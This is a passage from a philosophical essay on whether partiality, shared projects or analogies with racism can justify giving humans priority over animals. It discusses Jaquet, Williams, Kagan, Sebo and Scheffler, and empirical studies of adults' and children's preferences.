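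These writers are right that "fellow human" ordinarily means more than "member of *Homo sapiens*". But the extra meaning justifies partiality only if it refers to a connection between humans beyond a shared genome.

Mutual dependence is a better candidate. A man in Leeds drinks coffee that a woman in Colombia picked, and her local clinic may use a machine that his employer built. Most of this help is anonymous and paid for, but strangers keep one another alive through it. Mutual dependence doesn't include every human. Isolated peoples who refuse contact take no part in it, and nobody depends on Daniel, although he depends on others for everything.

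Dependence also ties people to animals. Beekeepers and their bees depend on each other, and farmed shrimp rely on the farmer for food and clean water. Clare Palmer, in *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010), argued that people owe care to pets and other animals they have made dependent, but don't owe the same care to wild animals with similar minds. Shrimp farmers, and perhaps their customers, could therefore have a special reason to be concerned about the shrimp. On Kolodny's account, a history of harm would call for amends, so having harmed the shrimp would not be a reason to give them the lowest priority.

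Common institutions might be a better basis for partiality towards humans. People share markets, courts and treaties, and international human rights law protects every human, including Daniel and people who have never heard of it. But it protects them because governments decided that it should. McMahan makes a related objection to the idea that our practices determine who counts as a fellow creature. Not long ago, societies shut many severely impaired people away in dismal institutions and ignored them. If shared practices created our tie to these people, the tie would have been weaker then, and ignoring them would itself have reduced the reason to help them. McMahan was objecting to a claim about moral status, but this implication is just as odd for a claim about partiality.

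The remaining candidate is a shared history or way of life. The philosopher Stephen Mulhall writes that to see someone as human is to see her as a fellow creature, with a place in a common life of language and culture. Kittay similarly speaks of a human form of life. Like Nozick's tapestry, these accounts base the tie between humans on more than biology. McMahan replies that the most severely impaired humans cannot take part in language and culture. If some simpler kind of participation is enough, then many dogs take part more fully than these humans do. A guide dog, for example, steers its owner through traffic and is loyal to her. Some highly rational psychopaths are so emotionally shallow that they may be further outside our common life than the dog is.

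Mulhall answers that humans who cannot take part in a common life are excluded by a kind of misfortune to which all humans are liable, whereas a dog's exclusion is no misfortune. McMahan objects that if sharing in a common life is what makes someone our fellow creature, the cause of a person's exclusion shouldn't matter. He adds that he was never liable to some human misfortunes, such as sickle-cell anaemia, an inherited disease he could have had only with different parents. In his example, some members of a group of African hunter-gatherers have the disease, and their language and culture are completely unfamiliar to him. Mulhall's view seems to imply that they have a weaker claim on McMahan than people with lesser misfortunes who share more of his life.

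This implication is less troubling for a defender of partiality, who already thinks that people may do more for those with whom they share more. But it shows that a common life cannot connect all humans to one another equally. Shared history is also not always a reason for solidarity. Much of it is conquest and slavery, and on Kolodny's account the descendants of those involved might have reasons to make amends or to keep their distance.

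None of these ties connects all humans and excludes all other animals. Still, together they make it likely that a person has more ties to a human stranger than to an unfamiliar shrimp. This could justify some partiality in most cases, but the reason for it would depend on facts that differ from one stranger to another.

### A dog and a stranger

People also have ties to particular animals, often stronger than their ties to human strangers. Suppose Ruth has lived with her dog for eleven years. The dog and a tourist she has never met are drowning, and she can save only one.

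Most people would say Ruth should save the tourist. The view that humans have larger interests can explain this, since he may lose decades of life and plans that mean a great deal to him. So can the view that humans have higher moral status. But partiality based on relationships favours the dog, because Ruth and her dog have walked together every morning and comforted each other through illness and grief, while she and the tourist share only a species and perhaps some distant economic connection.

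Suppose instead that the dog and the tourist have equal interests at stake. Both reach the beach with equally painful jellyfish stings that will have no after-effects, and Ruth has one dose of a painkiller that works on both. If all animals deserve equal moral consideration and only ties can justify favouring one, she should apparently be free to give the dose to the dog. Her relationship with the dog is much like those that Kolodny's account supports, and she has hardly any relationship with the tourist.

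McMahan illustrates how strong such a tie can be with the philosopher George Pitcher, who wrote a memoir about Lupa and Remus, two dogs that he and his partner took in and came to regard as their surrogate children. Pitcher thought that love for a dog could not be as deep and rich as love for a child, but could in some ways be just as intense. *Reasonable partiality and animal ethics* also gives moral importance to such bonds, which it calls *philia*, Aristotle's word for love or friendship. It argues that companion animals are at present the only animals that people can treat with unrestricted moral concern, because people exploit animals in so many other ways.

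A defender of human priority could reply that the tie between humans is stronger than it feels and outweighs eleven years of companionship. But the appeal to partiality was persuasive because it likened that tie to parenthood and friendship, in which people share a life. If a tie with none of the features of those relationships outweighs one with many of them, something other than partiality must explain why.

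The defender might say instead that the tourist has a claim on Ruth that no dog could have, because he can ask for the painkiller and demand an explanation if she refuses. This may be a good reason to treat him first, but it depends on his ability to hold others to account, not on his relationship with Ruth. An intelligent Martian with the painkiller would have the same reason to treat him first, and the reason would not apply if the tourist were a baby.

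The comparison with parents also suggests that the priority people ordinarily give humans isn't just partiality. Hardly anyone would complain if Ruth treated her own daughter's sting before a stranger's equally painful one, but many would complain if she treated her dog's before the stranger's. Steinbock's dog lover similarly feels obliged to feed an unknown child before the dog. Those who complain may be mistaken, but they think the human comes first even when the stronger tie is to the animal.

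Hardly anyone has such a tie to an insect or a shrimp. McMahan imagines having a pet garden snail called Cecil, whom he loves and thinks of as his best friend. He says that they still couldn't have an important relationship, because too little goes on in Cecil's mind, and that it would be irrational to make great sacrifices for him. The same is probably true of someone who keeps and names pet shrimp. Partiality will therefore rarely give anyone an extra reason to help the most numerous animals. But it does not weaken the reasons people already have to help them, just as a mother's love for her daughter does not make another child's illness less serious.

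### Projects and the future of humanity

People are also partial to their own projects. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Bernard Williams used the term "ground projects" for the commitments that give a person's life its point and give her a reason to go on living. He argued that it would be unreasonable to expect someone to abandon such a project whenever an impartial calculation required it, because without it she might have no reason to take an interest in the world. If Williams is right, a doctor who has spent thirty years trying to eliminate river blindness doesn't have to give up her work when she learns that a shrimp charity could prevent more suffering with the same money.

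This defence applies even if the doctor has no personal relationship with her patients, but it does not depend on their being human. A biologist who has spent thirty years developing a painless way to slaughter shrimp has just as good a reason to continue when the local hospital needs money. Ground projects can therefore justify some people's special concern for humans and other people's special concern for animals. They would support a general priority for humans only if nearly everyone shared a project specifically about humans.

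Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) may describe such a project. Scheffler uses "the afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He imagines that you will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He borrows a second scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early, but humanity will die out with the people now alive.

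Scheffler conjectures that in either case many activities would seem less worthwhile. There would be little point in starting a century-long research programme on cancer. He thinks the same would be true of much art and scholarship, whose value doesn't obviously depend on any future result, and perhaps even of some everyday pleasures. If so, our confidence in the value of what we do now depends on the belief that people will live after us. Scheffler adds that, in some respects, it matters more to us that people we will never know come into existence than that we survive.

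The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose comments appear in the same book, doubts that so much would lose its value. Friendship, music and relieving someone's pain seem worthwhile in themselves. Susan Wolf, another commentator, suggests that people could still find meaning in caring for one another. Everyone who knows some astronomy already expects humanity to die out eventually, and most carry on as before, so it is puzzling that the thought of extinction should be so damaging. Scheffler's conjecture is about how people would react, and some of that reaction might fade on reflection. The conjecture seems safest for projects that need successors, such as long-term research or building a fair legal system, and many people have such projects.

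Even so, his examples give little support to saving any particular stranger. In the infertility scenario, everyone now alive lives out a full life and keeps every friend they would otherwise have had, but they lose the prospect of future generations. A tourist's drowning or a shortage of hip replacements doesn't affect that prospect. Scheffler's argument gives people a reason to pay for tracking asteroids or preventing a catastrophic pandemic, but little guidance on how to divide money between existing people and shrimp when humanity's survival is not at stake.

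One could reply that strangers matter because they take part in the human project, such as by teaching children or growing food. But then a leading virologist would take priority over a retired waiter, and Daniel would have almost no priority. Limiting the project to those who understand its aims would exclude Daniel and every infant, while including anyone who contributes would also bring in guide dogs and honeybees. We could include everyone the project is meant to benefit, but that would assume that a common project should benefit humans first, which is the point in question.

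The successors may not even have to be human. Suppose that humans died out but that thousands of chimpanzees like Clara, with the minds of ordinary human adults, kept the hospitals and orchestras going, read our books and continued our research. People in the infertility scenario would probably take some comfort from this, because many of their projects would continue. They might still mourn the end of humanity, out of something like the loyalty that Williams described.

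Scheffler's argument is most useful in the extreme case where insects would gain more from the end of humanity than humans would lose. Anyone whose projects depend on future people has a strong agent-relative reason to resist humanity's end. The argument is much less useful against smaller demands, because humanity could spend a large share of its wealth on insects and still have a long future.

### Sebo's temporary priority

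Jeff Sebo's *The Rebugnant Conclusion* accepted in theory that enough ants could outweigh humans. His later book, *The Moral Circle* (2025), gives relationships a limited role. According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, Sebo denies that humans matter more than other animals or that we owe humans more, either individually or collectively. But he thinks we may give some priority to those with whom we have social bonds, to those we are better able to help, and to those we have harmed, who include many animals. He also thinks people who take care of themselves and those nearby can keep helping distant others for longer.

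Sebo applies the last point to humanity as a whole. He writes that "our species is still at an early stage in our education and development", and infers that we have both a right and a duty to prioritise ourselves to some extent. If humans can one day sustainably devote most of their resources to nonhumans, they might have a duty to do so.

Of these reasons, the appeal to social bonds is the clearest case of partiality. Being better able to help humans than shrimp would give even a Martian a reason to help humans, so that reason doesn't depend on being human. The point about education resembles a medical student's reason to study for her exams instead of volunteering at a shelter. She puts her own needs first for the sake of people she will help later, and this reason weakens once she has qualified. Reasons based on social bonds don't weaken in this way, but these bonds don't extend to all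 of humanity.

In reply, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a runaway trolley with a human stranger on one track and two ants on the other. The stranger comes from another country and has no special relationship with the person at the switch, while the ants may even come from that person's own yard. The stranger and the ants are equally easy to save, so the appeal to what we can do for others doesn't justify favouring the stranger either. If all beings with moral standing have an equal stake in life, and lives add up, it seems we must send the trolley towards the human.

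Sebo is not committed to that verdict, because he treats these principles only as having a real chance of being correct. The simplest way to justify saving the stranger is to reject the claim that his stake in life is no larger than an ant's. But the example shows that Sebo's relational reasons cannot protect humans in general. One could try to repair them by adding Goodyer's idea that all humans may favour one another. This would permit the person at the switch to save the stranger from abroad, and even a slight tie might be enough to outweigh two ants' lives. However, Goodyer's permission doesn't apply to a visiting Martian, whom most people would also expect to save the stranger.

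Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also challenge Sebo's assumption that humans may meet their own needs while helping others. They say that if the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours, his mild advice is like urging a murderous slave owner to beat and lynch people slightly less. Partiality can answer part of this objection. Many moral theories let people keep something for themselves even when others need it more, and Scheffler once defended such a permission. But the slave owner is harming people, not just failing to share with them, and partiality is a much weaker excuse for harming, as McMahan showed by comparing a father's child with a stranger.

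### Who may act on partiality

The case for acting on partiality is strongest when people decide how to spend their own money. They may give to a hospital because their neighbours use it, or because they feel close to other humans in general. But people cannot rely on such ties in every role. A judge may spend his savings on his daughter's education, but he must not hear her case.

Governments put their own citizens first, and most people think they are entitled to. But this partiality is towards citizens rather than humans, so it gives a government reason to favour its own citizens over foreigners as well as over shrimp. John Basl and Gina Schouten argued in 2018 that a state may coerce people only with democratic authorisation or when coercion is necessary to protect people's interests as citizens. If they are right, a government might lack the authority to ban a practice that wrongs animals.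 That would limit what a government may force people to do for animals, but it wouldn't show that human interests deserve more weight when officials choose between two policies they have the authority to adopt.

It also matters whether an official's job is to represent humans or to judge fairly between humans and animals. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes that panels of citizens should decide which precautions are proportionate when a policy might hurt beings that may be sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect such panels to protect established human interests. They consider a panel on which each species has representatives in proportion to its numbers, its likelihood of being sentient and its degree of sentience. If insects are 10 per cent likely to have a millionth of human sentience, the panel would need about a hundred representatives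 for insects for every one for humans. They see nothing in Birch's principles that obviously justifies favouring humans as heavily as an ordinary panel would.

Partiality might give the panel a reason to favour humans if its job were to speak for the public, as a union negotiator speaks for her members. If its job is to decide what humans owe to insects, its members are more like a judge whose daughter is in court. Humans may be the only judges available, since insects cannot serve on the panel, but that is a reason for the members to be wary of their sympathy for other humans.

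Trustees have another kind of reason. A woman who manages a hospital's endowment has to spend it on patients, even if she thinks shrimp need the money more. She has this duty because she accepted the post and donors gave the money for that purpose. A Martian in the same post would have the same duty. Likewise, a human who manages a fund for shrimp may not transfer the money to a hospital because the patients are fellow humans.

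Partiality gives a third party with no ties to either side no reason to favour humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine an alien visitor who has our science and our range of ethical views and whose task is to balance the interests of everyone on Earth. They doubt that it would give humans the priority that a human panel would. If Goodyer is right that humans and other animals are equally considerable, humans could not accuse the visitor of a moral mistake for giving equal weight to equal interests. They could only explain that they have a permission to favour humans which the visitor lacks.

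Humans sometimes take on a similar role. Suppose the donor asks an economist whether the hospital or the shrimp campaign would prevent more suffering. The economist may be fond of humanity, but she shouldn't add a bonus for human patients to her estimate, just as she shouldn't add one if her brother is on the waiting list. If she reports that the shrimp campaign would prevent more, the donor may still be free to choose the hospital, but a tie to the patients is no reason to dispute the estimate.

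## Whether favouring humans is like favouring one's race

A white donor who gave only to white patients could say that he was looking after his own, and so could a donor who chose a hospital over shrimp because the patients are human. Most people would condemn the first donor, and if favouring humans is like favouring one's race, they should condemn the second too. Some defences of human priority provide a way to distinguish the two donors, but with others it is hard to do so.

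### The case for the comparison

Suppose a nurse gives Black patients less pain relief than white patients with the same injuries. Skin colour makes no difference to how much an injury hurts or how the pain affects the rest of a patient's life, so it gives the nurse no reason to care less about a Black patient's pain. Singer and Rachels make the same point about species. If a woman and a dog have equally bad burns, the woman's species doesn't make her burn worse for her than the dog's burn is for the dog.

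Rachels illustrated this with *The Teacher from Mars*, a science fiction story by Eando Binder in which students on Earth abuse their Martian teacher. The teacher has the intelligence, feelings and concerns of an ordinary human, but a different body. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Jaquet turns the idea behind this example into the principle that we should give equal weight to the equal interests of beings that differ only in "merely biological" properties, which are bodily features that imply nothing about the mind. The principle explains why it would be unfair to neglect someone's interests because of their sex, grey eyes or small feet. Jaquet argues that being human is also merely biological, since some humans have severe cognitive impairments.

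Jaquet (2024), in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, adds an argument from evolution. Richard Dawkins imagined a chain in which a man holds his father's hand, the father holds his own father's, and so on back to an ancestor we share with chimpanzees, from which a second line leads to a living chimpanzee. Any choice of where humans begin in this chain would be arbitrary. Jaquet infers that being human cannot determine how much anyone counts, because that can't depend on an arbitrary choice. This argument is weaker, because sentience probably evolved gradually too, and Jaquet accepts that sentience matters. A gradual boundary is also a problem only for those who think that moral weight changes abruptly at the edge of our species, and one could instead hold that it fades along the chain.

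### What rejecting racism commits us to

Singer thinks we should oppose racism whatever the facts about people's abilities turn out to be. He therefore bases human equality on equal consideration of interests, a principle that also covers animals. Jaquet points out that a narrower principle, which gives equal weight to the equal interests of all humans, would secure human equality just as well. It would also fit the common belief that only humans are equals. So a person can consistently reject racism and put humans first.

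The Martian teacher is a counterexample to the narrower principle, since his students wrong him although he isn't human. But he is a person, so a defender of human priority could extend the principle to say that bodily differences don't matter between persons. This would leave open how much a pig counts, so the comparison with racism doesn't refute human priority on its own. The defender still has to explain why Daniel, who is not a person, should have more protection than a chimpanzee with a similar mind.

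### Williams on how racists argue

In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams argues that racism and the preference for humans differ in the reasons people give for them. Few racists or sexists, he says, ever thought that "he's black" or "she's a woman" was a reason by itself. Among like-minded people, they discriminated without being asked why. When they had to justify themselves to their victims, to outsiders or to their own consciences, they claimed that Black people and women had weaker intellects or morals. These claims were at least the right sort of thing to be reasons, but they were false, and people believed them because they helped to keep the system going. By contrast, people openly give "it's a human being" as a reason and don't seem to need a further claim to support it.

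In passages that Grau quotes, Savulescu objects that this difference is contingent, since racists could have treated race as a basic reason, and people who favour humans could offer bad rationalisations, such as that humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work and never claimed that they had to.

Grau is right about what Williams meant, but the description is only partly accurate. Steinbock and Cohen both answered Singer by citing human capacities, and people who eat meat sometimes say that animals are stupid or hardly feel pain. Racists did much the same when they had to justify themselves. Williams also concedes that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference. A critic could say that the prejudice is so deep that we can't articulate reasons for it, or that we profess it openly because no animal can demand a justification.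 A racist who stopped talking about intelligence and just said "he's white" would still be just as racist, though more honest.

Williams sees another difference, which is that the only question about animals is how humans should treat them, whereas a white man who thinks the same about Black people or women is already prejudiced. His point identifies refusing to listen to people who can speak for themselves as a wrong that is common in racism but can't be done to animals. But racism also involves other wrongs. If the nurse's patients were newborns, none could ask her for a justification, but she would still be a racist if she gave the Black babies less pain relief.

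### Whether a considered intuition can be a prejudice

Kagan argues that Singer has failed to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice, which Kagan defines as a view that someone holds on evidence they wouldn't accept as adequate for other views. A speciesist who finds it obvious that human pain matters more is relying on intuition, but so is everyone else in ethics. In a passage quoted on the bioethics site BioEdge, Kagan asks what argument Singer has for the step Singer expresses as "pain is pain". Kagan also thinks that only intuition supports Singer's own line between beings that can feel and things that can't.

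Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, replies that a racist could argue the same way. If it can matter whether a pain belongs to a human, a racist could claim that it matters whether it belongs to a white man. Kagan sees a difference because racists rely on false factual claims, but a racist could give up those claims and keep the intuition. If he accepted similar intuitions on other subjects, he might not be merely prejudiced by Kagan's definition, but he would still be wrong. So even if Kagan's conclusion is true, it is modest. Singer says he always objected to speciesists giving unequal weight to equal interests, not to how they form their beliefs. This fits poorly with his own definition of speciesism as a prejudice, but it means that his main argument doesn't depend on the charge of prejudice.

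Director (2021), in *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, also concludes that a person can accept speciesism without being prejudiced, and infers that Singer's step from rejecting racism to rejecting speciesism is unsound. Director argues for this differently from Kagan, because many philosophers have found Kagan's argument deeply unsatisfactory. The objection works if Singer's comparison is that racism and speciesism are both prejudices, but not if it is that both give weight to a merely biological difference, since someone can do that without prejudice and still be mistaken.

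Hopster adds that fairness and non-discrimination support Singer's principle, while the speciesist's principle relies on favouritism, which we usually distrust. But we don't distrust a father's favouritism towards his children, and an appeal to fairness doesn't settle whether we owe animals the same fairness we owe humans. Hopster's better point is that speciesist intuitions, like racist ones, benefit the people who have them. Psychologists have found that speciesist and racist attitudes are related, though the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog rightly treats the moral question separately.

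Kagan's comparison of the two lines also omits how much suffering each would discount. A line at sentience excludes only things that cannot suffer, such as stones, while a line at humanity also excludes pigs, which can suffer a great deal. Both lines may rest on intuition, but the intuition behind the second needs more support because it would justify discounting so much suffering.

The Prindle Institute's *Why Speciesism Is Not a Prejudice* argues that the speciesist's intuition has more support than the racist's because it fits better with our other settled judgements. Everyone agrees that eye colour and hair colour are morally irrelevant, and skin colour is very similar to them. The essay claims that species is a deeper fact about an individual, and that we don't generally regard anything similar to it as irrelevant. According to the essay, a racist whose family woke up with brown skin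 would probably not treat them differently, but most people would treat their families differently if they woke up as cockroaches, with the minds of cockroaches.

But sex is not a superficial trait either, and most of us agree that it doesn't affect how much someone's pain matters. Also, in the cockroach example, the family's minds change along with their species. In Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, Gregor Samsa wakes up as a giant insect but can still think and worry about missing his train, and most readers feel that his family should go on caring for him. This suggests that in the essay's example, the change in the family's minds matters more than the change of species.

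### Loyalty to one's race

Jaquet calls the partialist's view "indexical speciesism". A racist could also say that he doesn't think white people are better and just cares more about his own. The partialist therefore needs a tie that connects all humans and that people don't have merely by sharing a race.

Shared biology is unlikely to justify special concern for humans. Jaquet tests the idea on parenthood, the most familiar biological tie that seems to create special duties. In his example, Jim and Pam want a child, but Jim is infertile, so he steals some of Sam's sperm and Pam becomes pregnant with it. Jaquet thinks that Jim, not Sam, has special duties to the baby. He also thinks it would be wrong for parents to give less weight to an adopted child's interests than to a biological child's. If shared genes matter so little within a family, they can hardly matter much between strangers, which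 is one reason to agree with McMahan that shared species is as weak a tie as shared race.

Members of a race can also have the kind of social or historical ties that the partialist will probably say humans share. Black Americans under segregation endured the same hardships and relied on one another, and many people who admire their solidarity condemn solidarity among white supremacists. Williams noticed that people often approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups but not in dominant ones, and he left open why. Perhaps it is because solidarity usually helps the weak to resist wrongs and the strong to commit them. If so, loyalty to humanity looks much better in his story about the aliens, where humans are the weaker side, than on a farm, where they are the stronger.

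A more promising reply is that racial favouritism wrongs people in ways that favouring humans doesn't wrong animals. The white donor treats Black patients as outsiders in a society where they are supposed to be his equals, and if enough people give as he does, they make those patients second-class citizens. A shrimp can't feel insulted and has no citizenship to lose. This difference is real, and it gives people a reason to condemn the white donor without condemning the one who favours humans. But the nurse's newborn patients don't understand the insult either, and her conduct is wrong in large part because she leaves them in pain.

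### The argument from discordance

A direct defence of speciesism appeals to species itself, as Williams does, while an indirect defence appeals to something that usually goes with being human, such as reason or language. The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks compared this distinction to the difference between a sexist who says that men should have certain jobs because they are men and one who says that men have the traits these jobs require. Most defenders of human priority prefer an indirect defence, because species alone seems unlikely to matter morally.

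The overlap argument attacks indirect defences by finding exceptions. Jaquet offers an argument that would apply even without exceptions. He imagines a planet with two races of aliens, the hairy, who are all happy, and the bald, who are all miserable. Rick, who is bald, believes that the interests of the miserable count for more, so he gives bald aliens priority. Jaquet says that Rick isn't a racist, because he is responding to their misery and not their baldness. By contrast, a man who favours white people because of their race is a racist, even if he justifies it afterwards by saying that they are cleverer.

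People can therefore discriminate because of one feature while citing another as their justification. Jaquet mentions a 2011 study of parole decisions in Israel, in which judges granted about 65 per cent of requests just after a food break and a steadily smaller share until the next break. Critics have disputed whether hunger or tiredness explains the pattern, but if either does, the judges would still have cited the evidence in each case as their reason.

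Jaquet then proposes what he calls the principle of concordance, that a feature can justify discriminating only on the basis of that same feature. If misery gives interests extra weight, Rick is justified. Another alien who favoured the bald because they were bald would not be, even if he helped exactly the same individuals. The argument from discordance applies this to speciesism:

1. Speciesism is discrimination caused by species.
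2. A feature can justify only discrimination that the same feature causes.
3. Indirect defences cite a feature other than species.
4. Therefore, no indirect defence can justify speciesism.

If the argument works, intelligence and rationality can't justify favouring humans as such, even if every human has them and no animal does. The argument also applies to traits nobody can observe, such as the rational essence that Jaquet takes Cohen to attribute to all humans. The overlap argument is hard to apply to such traits because we can't check who has them.

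One objection is that we often use one feature as a sign of another. Pete wants to avoid eating sentient beings but can't observe sentience directly, so he checks for a centralised nervous system, and eats aubergines but not fish. Similarly, Shelly might believe that modal persons count for more, and treat being human as a sign of modal personhood. Jaquet replies that neither case is a counterexample, because Pete really discriminates on the basis of sentience and Shelly on the basis of modal personhood.

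He supports this reply with a variation on Rick's story, in which hairy aliens are usually, but not always, happy, and Rick uses hair as a sign of happiness. Then a parasite that lives on hair makes the hairy aliens as unhappy as the bald ones. As soon as Rick finds out, he stops favouring the bald and looks for a better sign. Pete's case is more complicated because he will sometimes make mistakes, so strictly speaking he responds to his belief that an animal is sentient. Jaquet suggests we could either extend the principle to cover such beliefs or say that the belief itself justifies what Pete does.

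We can test people who say they favour humans because humans can reason in a similar way. If that were the whole explanation, they would stop favouring Daniel when they learned that he can't reason, and would start treating Clara, the chimpanzee who can, as an equal. Many people would probably accept Clara as an equal, but few would stop favouring Daniel. This suggests that species is part of why they favour humans, and Jaquet cites psychological experiments that also suggest this.

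Another objection is that the argument makes no practical difference. People could favour humans for being modal persons rather than for being human, and pigs would be no better off. Jaquet admits that the argument from discordance can't rule this out. He tentatively suggests instead that the main evidence for giving modal persons extra weight is our strong sense that humans count for more than cats or pigs. This sense is a response to species, so if species is morally irrelevant, it is poor evidence for any principle.

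An intuition that responds to species could still be a good guide to what matters morally, if nearly all humans had some morally important feature that animals lack. Similarly, a hiker may recognise a viper by the pattern on its back, and her fear is a good guide to danger even though the pattern isn't what makes the snake dangerous. But we know about venom independently of the hiker's fear, and we would need some independent reason to think that modal personhood matters. Kagan hoped to find one, but his critics doubt that he has.

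The principle of concordance also seems to concern people's motives more than what they should do. If a prisoner deserved parole, the judge should have granted it, even if he did so only because he had just had lunch. Similarly, a doctor might treat an injured hiker before an injured deer simply because the hiker is human. If the hiker has much more to lose, the doctor has helped the right patient for a poor reason. Her attitude could lead her to choose wrongly when an animal has more at stake, but that doesn't mean she should have treated the deer first.

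### Which defences can answer the comparison

The comparison with racism is most damaging to defences like Cohen's, which base an individual's status on what is normal for its species. As 1000-Word Philosophy's *Speciesism* (2014) points out, even if a racist were right that most members of his race had some special characteristic, this wouldn't justify treating all of them as special. Cohen would face this objection about Daniel even if he gave Clara full status.

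Williams's defence satisfies the principle of concordance, because it justifies special concern for humans by the same feature that motivates it. But he offers little explanation of why species should be a basic reason for concern when race is not. He can condemn racists for their lies and violence, but not for treating group membership as a reason in itself. Grau's reply that "human being" means more than a biological category only partly helps, because racists have also read more than biology into race. Partialists can point to ties between humans that don't depend on biology, but these ties are uneven, and some people have stronger ones to their own ethnic group than to humanity.

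Kagan can answer the comparison with favouring one's race more clearly, because his hierarchy ranks individuals by what they are or could have been, whatever group they belong to. But it doesn't favour humans as such, and it gives no extra status to humans who could never have been persons. The comparison applies only when interests are equal, so it doesn't apply to someone who puts humans first only when they have more at stake. On that view, though, if a woman and a dog had equally bad burns and there was one dose of painkiller, we would have to toss a coin to decide which of them got it.

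## Whether human priority would survive fuller information and consistency

If a woman and a dog had equally bad burns and there was only one dose of painkiller, most people would probably give it to the woman rather than toss a coin. Whether they would still do so after ideal reflection depends on why they favour her. Someone who thinks dogs hardly feel burns could learn otherwise, but someone who simply cares more about humans has no such belief to correct. Psychologists have tried to separate these motives by asking people to choose between humans and animals with equal mental capacities.

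### When humans and animals have equal minds

Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, report six online studies of Americans. They recruited 2,217 people and analysed the answers of 1,919, excluding most of the others because they failed attention or comprehension checks. In one study, 250 people read about chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans, some of whom had higher mental capacities than others. Participants were told that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same mental capacities, and that all the individuals could suffer equally. They were then asked which of two individuals with a fatal disease should get the only dose of medicine. When both had the higher capacities, 78 per cent favoured the human, 3 per cent favoured the chimpanzee, and the rest thought both choices equally right. When only the chimpanzee had the higher capacities,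 66 per cent still favoured the human.

In another study, 253 people chose which of two individuals to save, and some of the individuals were chimpanzees with the minds of ordinary adult humans or better. When a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental capacities, 70 per cent favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had greater capacities, 53 per cent favoured the human and 29 per cent the chimpanzee. Mental capacity therefore matters to people, but it doesn't fully explain why they put humans first. They also give it more weight when comparing chimpanzees than when comparing humans, since 62 per cent would save the more capable of two chimpanzees and only 51 per cent the more capable of two humans. A person who noticed this difference in her own answers would have to change one of them or justify the difference.

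The researchers also tested whether people think like Carl Cohen, who based an individual's rights on what is normal for its kind. They asked 559 people to compare humans with monkeys or with imaginary aliens called Atlans. Some read that typical Atlans think as well as humans do, and others read that they have much more basic minds. Averaged over four choices in which the individuals' own capacities varied, 55 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second favoured the humans, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among those who compared humans with monkeys, 85 per cent favoured the humans. Cohen's argument could still be sound, but it doesn't seem to describe how most people think.

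Partiality fits the results better. In a study, 214 people read a story in which everyone had an advanced mind and the rescuer was either a human or an Atlan. Of those who read about a human rescuer, 56 per cent said she should save a human before an Atlan, and 43 per cent said she should flip a coin. Of those who read about an Atlan rescuer, 40 per cent said it should save a fellow Atlan before a human. When the Atlan had to choose between a human and an alien of a third species, 72 per cent said it should flip a coin. This Atlan is in much the same position as a Martian with no ties to anyone on Earth, and most participants evidently thought it had no reason to put the human first.

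However, 18 per cent thought the Atlan should save the human in that case, while 10 per cent chose the other alien. People were also more willing to say that humans should favour humans than that Atlans should favour Atlans. Caviola and colleagues infer that some people value humans more in an absolute sense. They suggest that this bias may be mostly implicit and that most people might reject it on reflection.

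The last study suggests that people may also be biased against animals in particular. When participants were asked whether they should harm a non-human to help a human, 57 per cent were willing to harm a monkey, but only 35 per cent were willing to harm an Atlan with the same mental capacities. The researchers call this finding exploratory, and participants may simply have found clever monkeys harder to imagine than clever aliens. But if people do treat a being worse just because they think of it as an animal, that bias would be hard to defend once they noticed it.

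### Children, adults and a hundred dogs

Children put humans first much less often than adults do. Wilks et al. (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 207 children aged five to nine and 222 American adults to imagine two sinking boats, only one of which they could save. One boat carried people and the other carried dogs or pigs, in numbers from one to a hundred. With one person and one dog, 85 per cent of adults saved the person and 8 per cent the dog. Among the children, 35 per cent saved the person, 28 per cent saved the dog, and the rest couldn't decide. With one person and a hundred dogs, 71 per cent of the children saved the dogs, while 61 per cent of the adults saved the person. Many adults therefore don't think a human life comes first however many dogs are at stake.

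In a smaller study, 61 children and 64 adults said what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. The results were similar, so the children weren't just reporting which animals they liked. In the larger study, children rated the intelligence and sentience of humans, dogs and pigs much as adults did, which suggests that the two groups' disagreement isn't mainly about animal minds.

Wilks et al. suggest that adults' strong preference for humans may be an ideology learned from their society. Learning a view late doesn't make it false, and children may have a weaker preference because they don't yet understand how much a person loses by dying. But the difference between children and adults makes it harder to claim that the adult preference is simply part of human nature.

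A later paper, *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), varied species and intelligence separately. It tested 58 children and 64 adults in the United States and 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. Participants heard that a magical snowfall long ago had made some people and some monkeys much cleverer than others, but that all could feel pain and emotions equally. In both countries, children were less likely than adults to favour the human, regardless of intelligence. In the American sample, this difference was not statistically significant when the monkey was clever and the human was not. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues as evidence that Polish children value monkeys more than Polish adults do.

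### Whether most people are speciesists

Some philosophers deny that most people favour humans because of their species. Travis Timmerman argues that even people who call themselves speciesists probably aren't. In *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, Jaquet (2025) describes and then criticises Timmerman's two main cases. In the first, human parents have a baby, Anomaly, whose huge mutation makes her genetically a member of a different species. She looks like any other baby but will never be cleverer than an average dog. In the second, Irene is a human with the mind of a dog, and Dr. Moreau gives her a drug that makes her look exactly like a dog but leaves her DNA unchanged.

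If DNA determines species, Anomaly isn't human, and if observable traits determine it, Irene isn't. Timmerman expects self-described speciesists to find it absurd that either has a lower moral status than other humans, and therefore to give up the belief that all humans have a higher status than all non-humans. He infers that they never really held this belief. He compares these speciesists to Keegan, a vegan who says it is wrong to eat any animal but would take this back if he thought about oysters, which Timmerman assumes can't feel anything.

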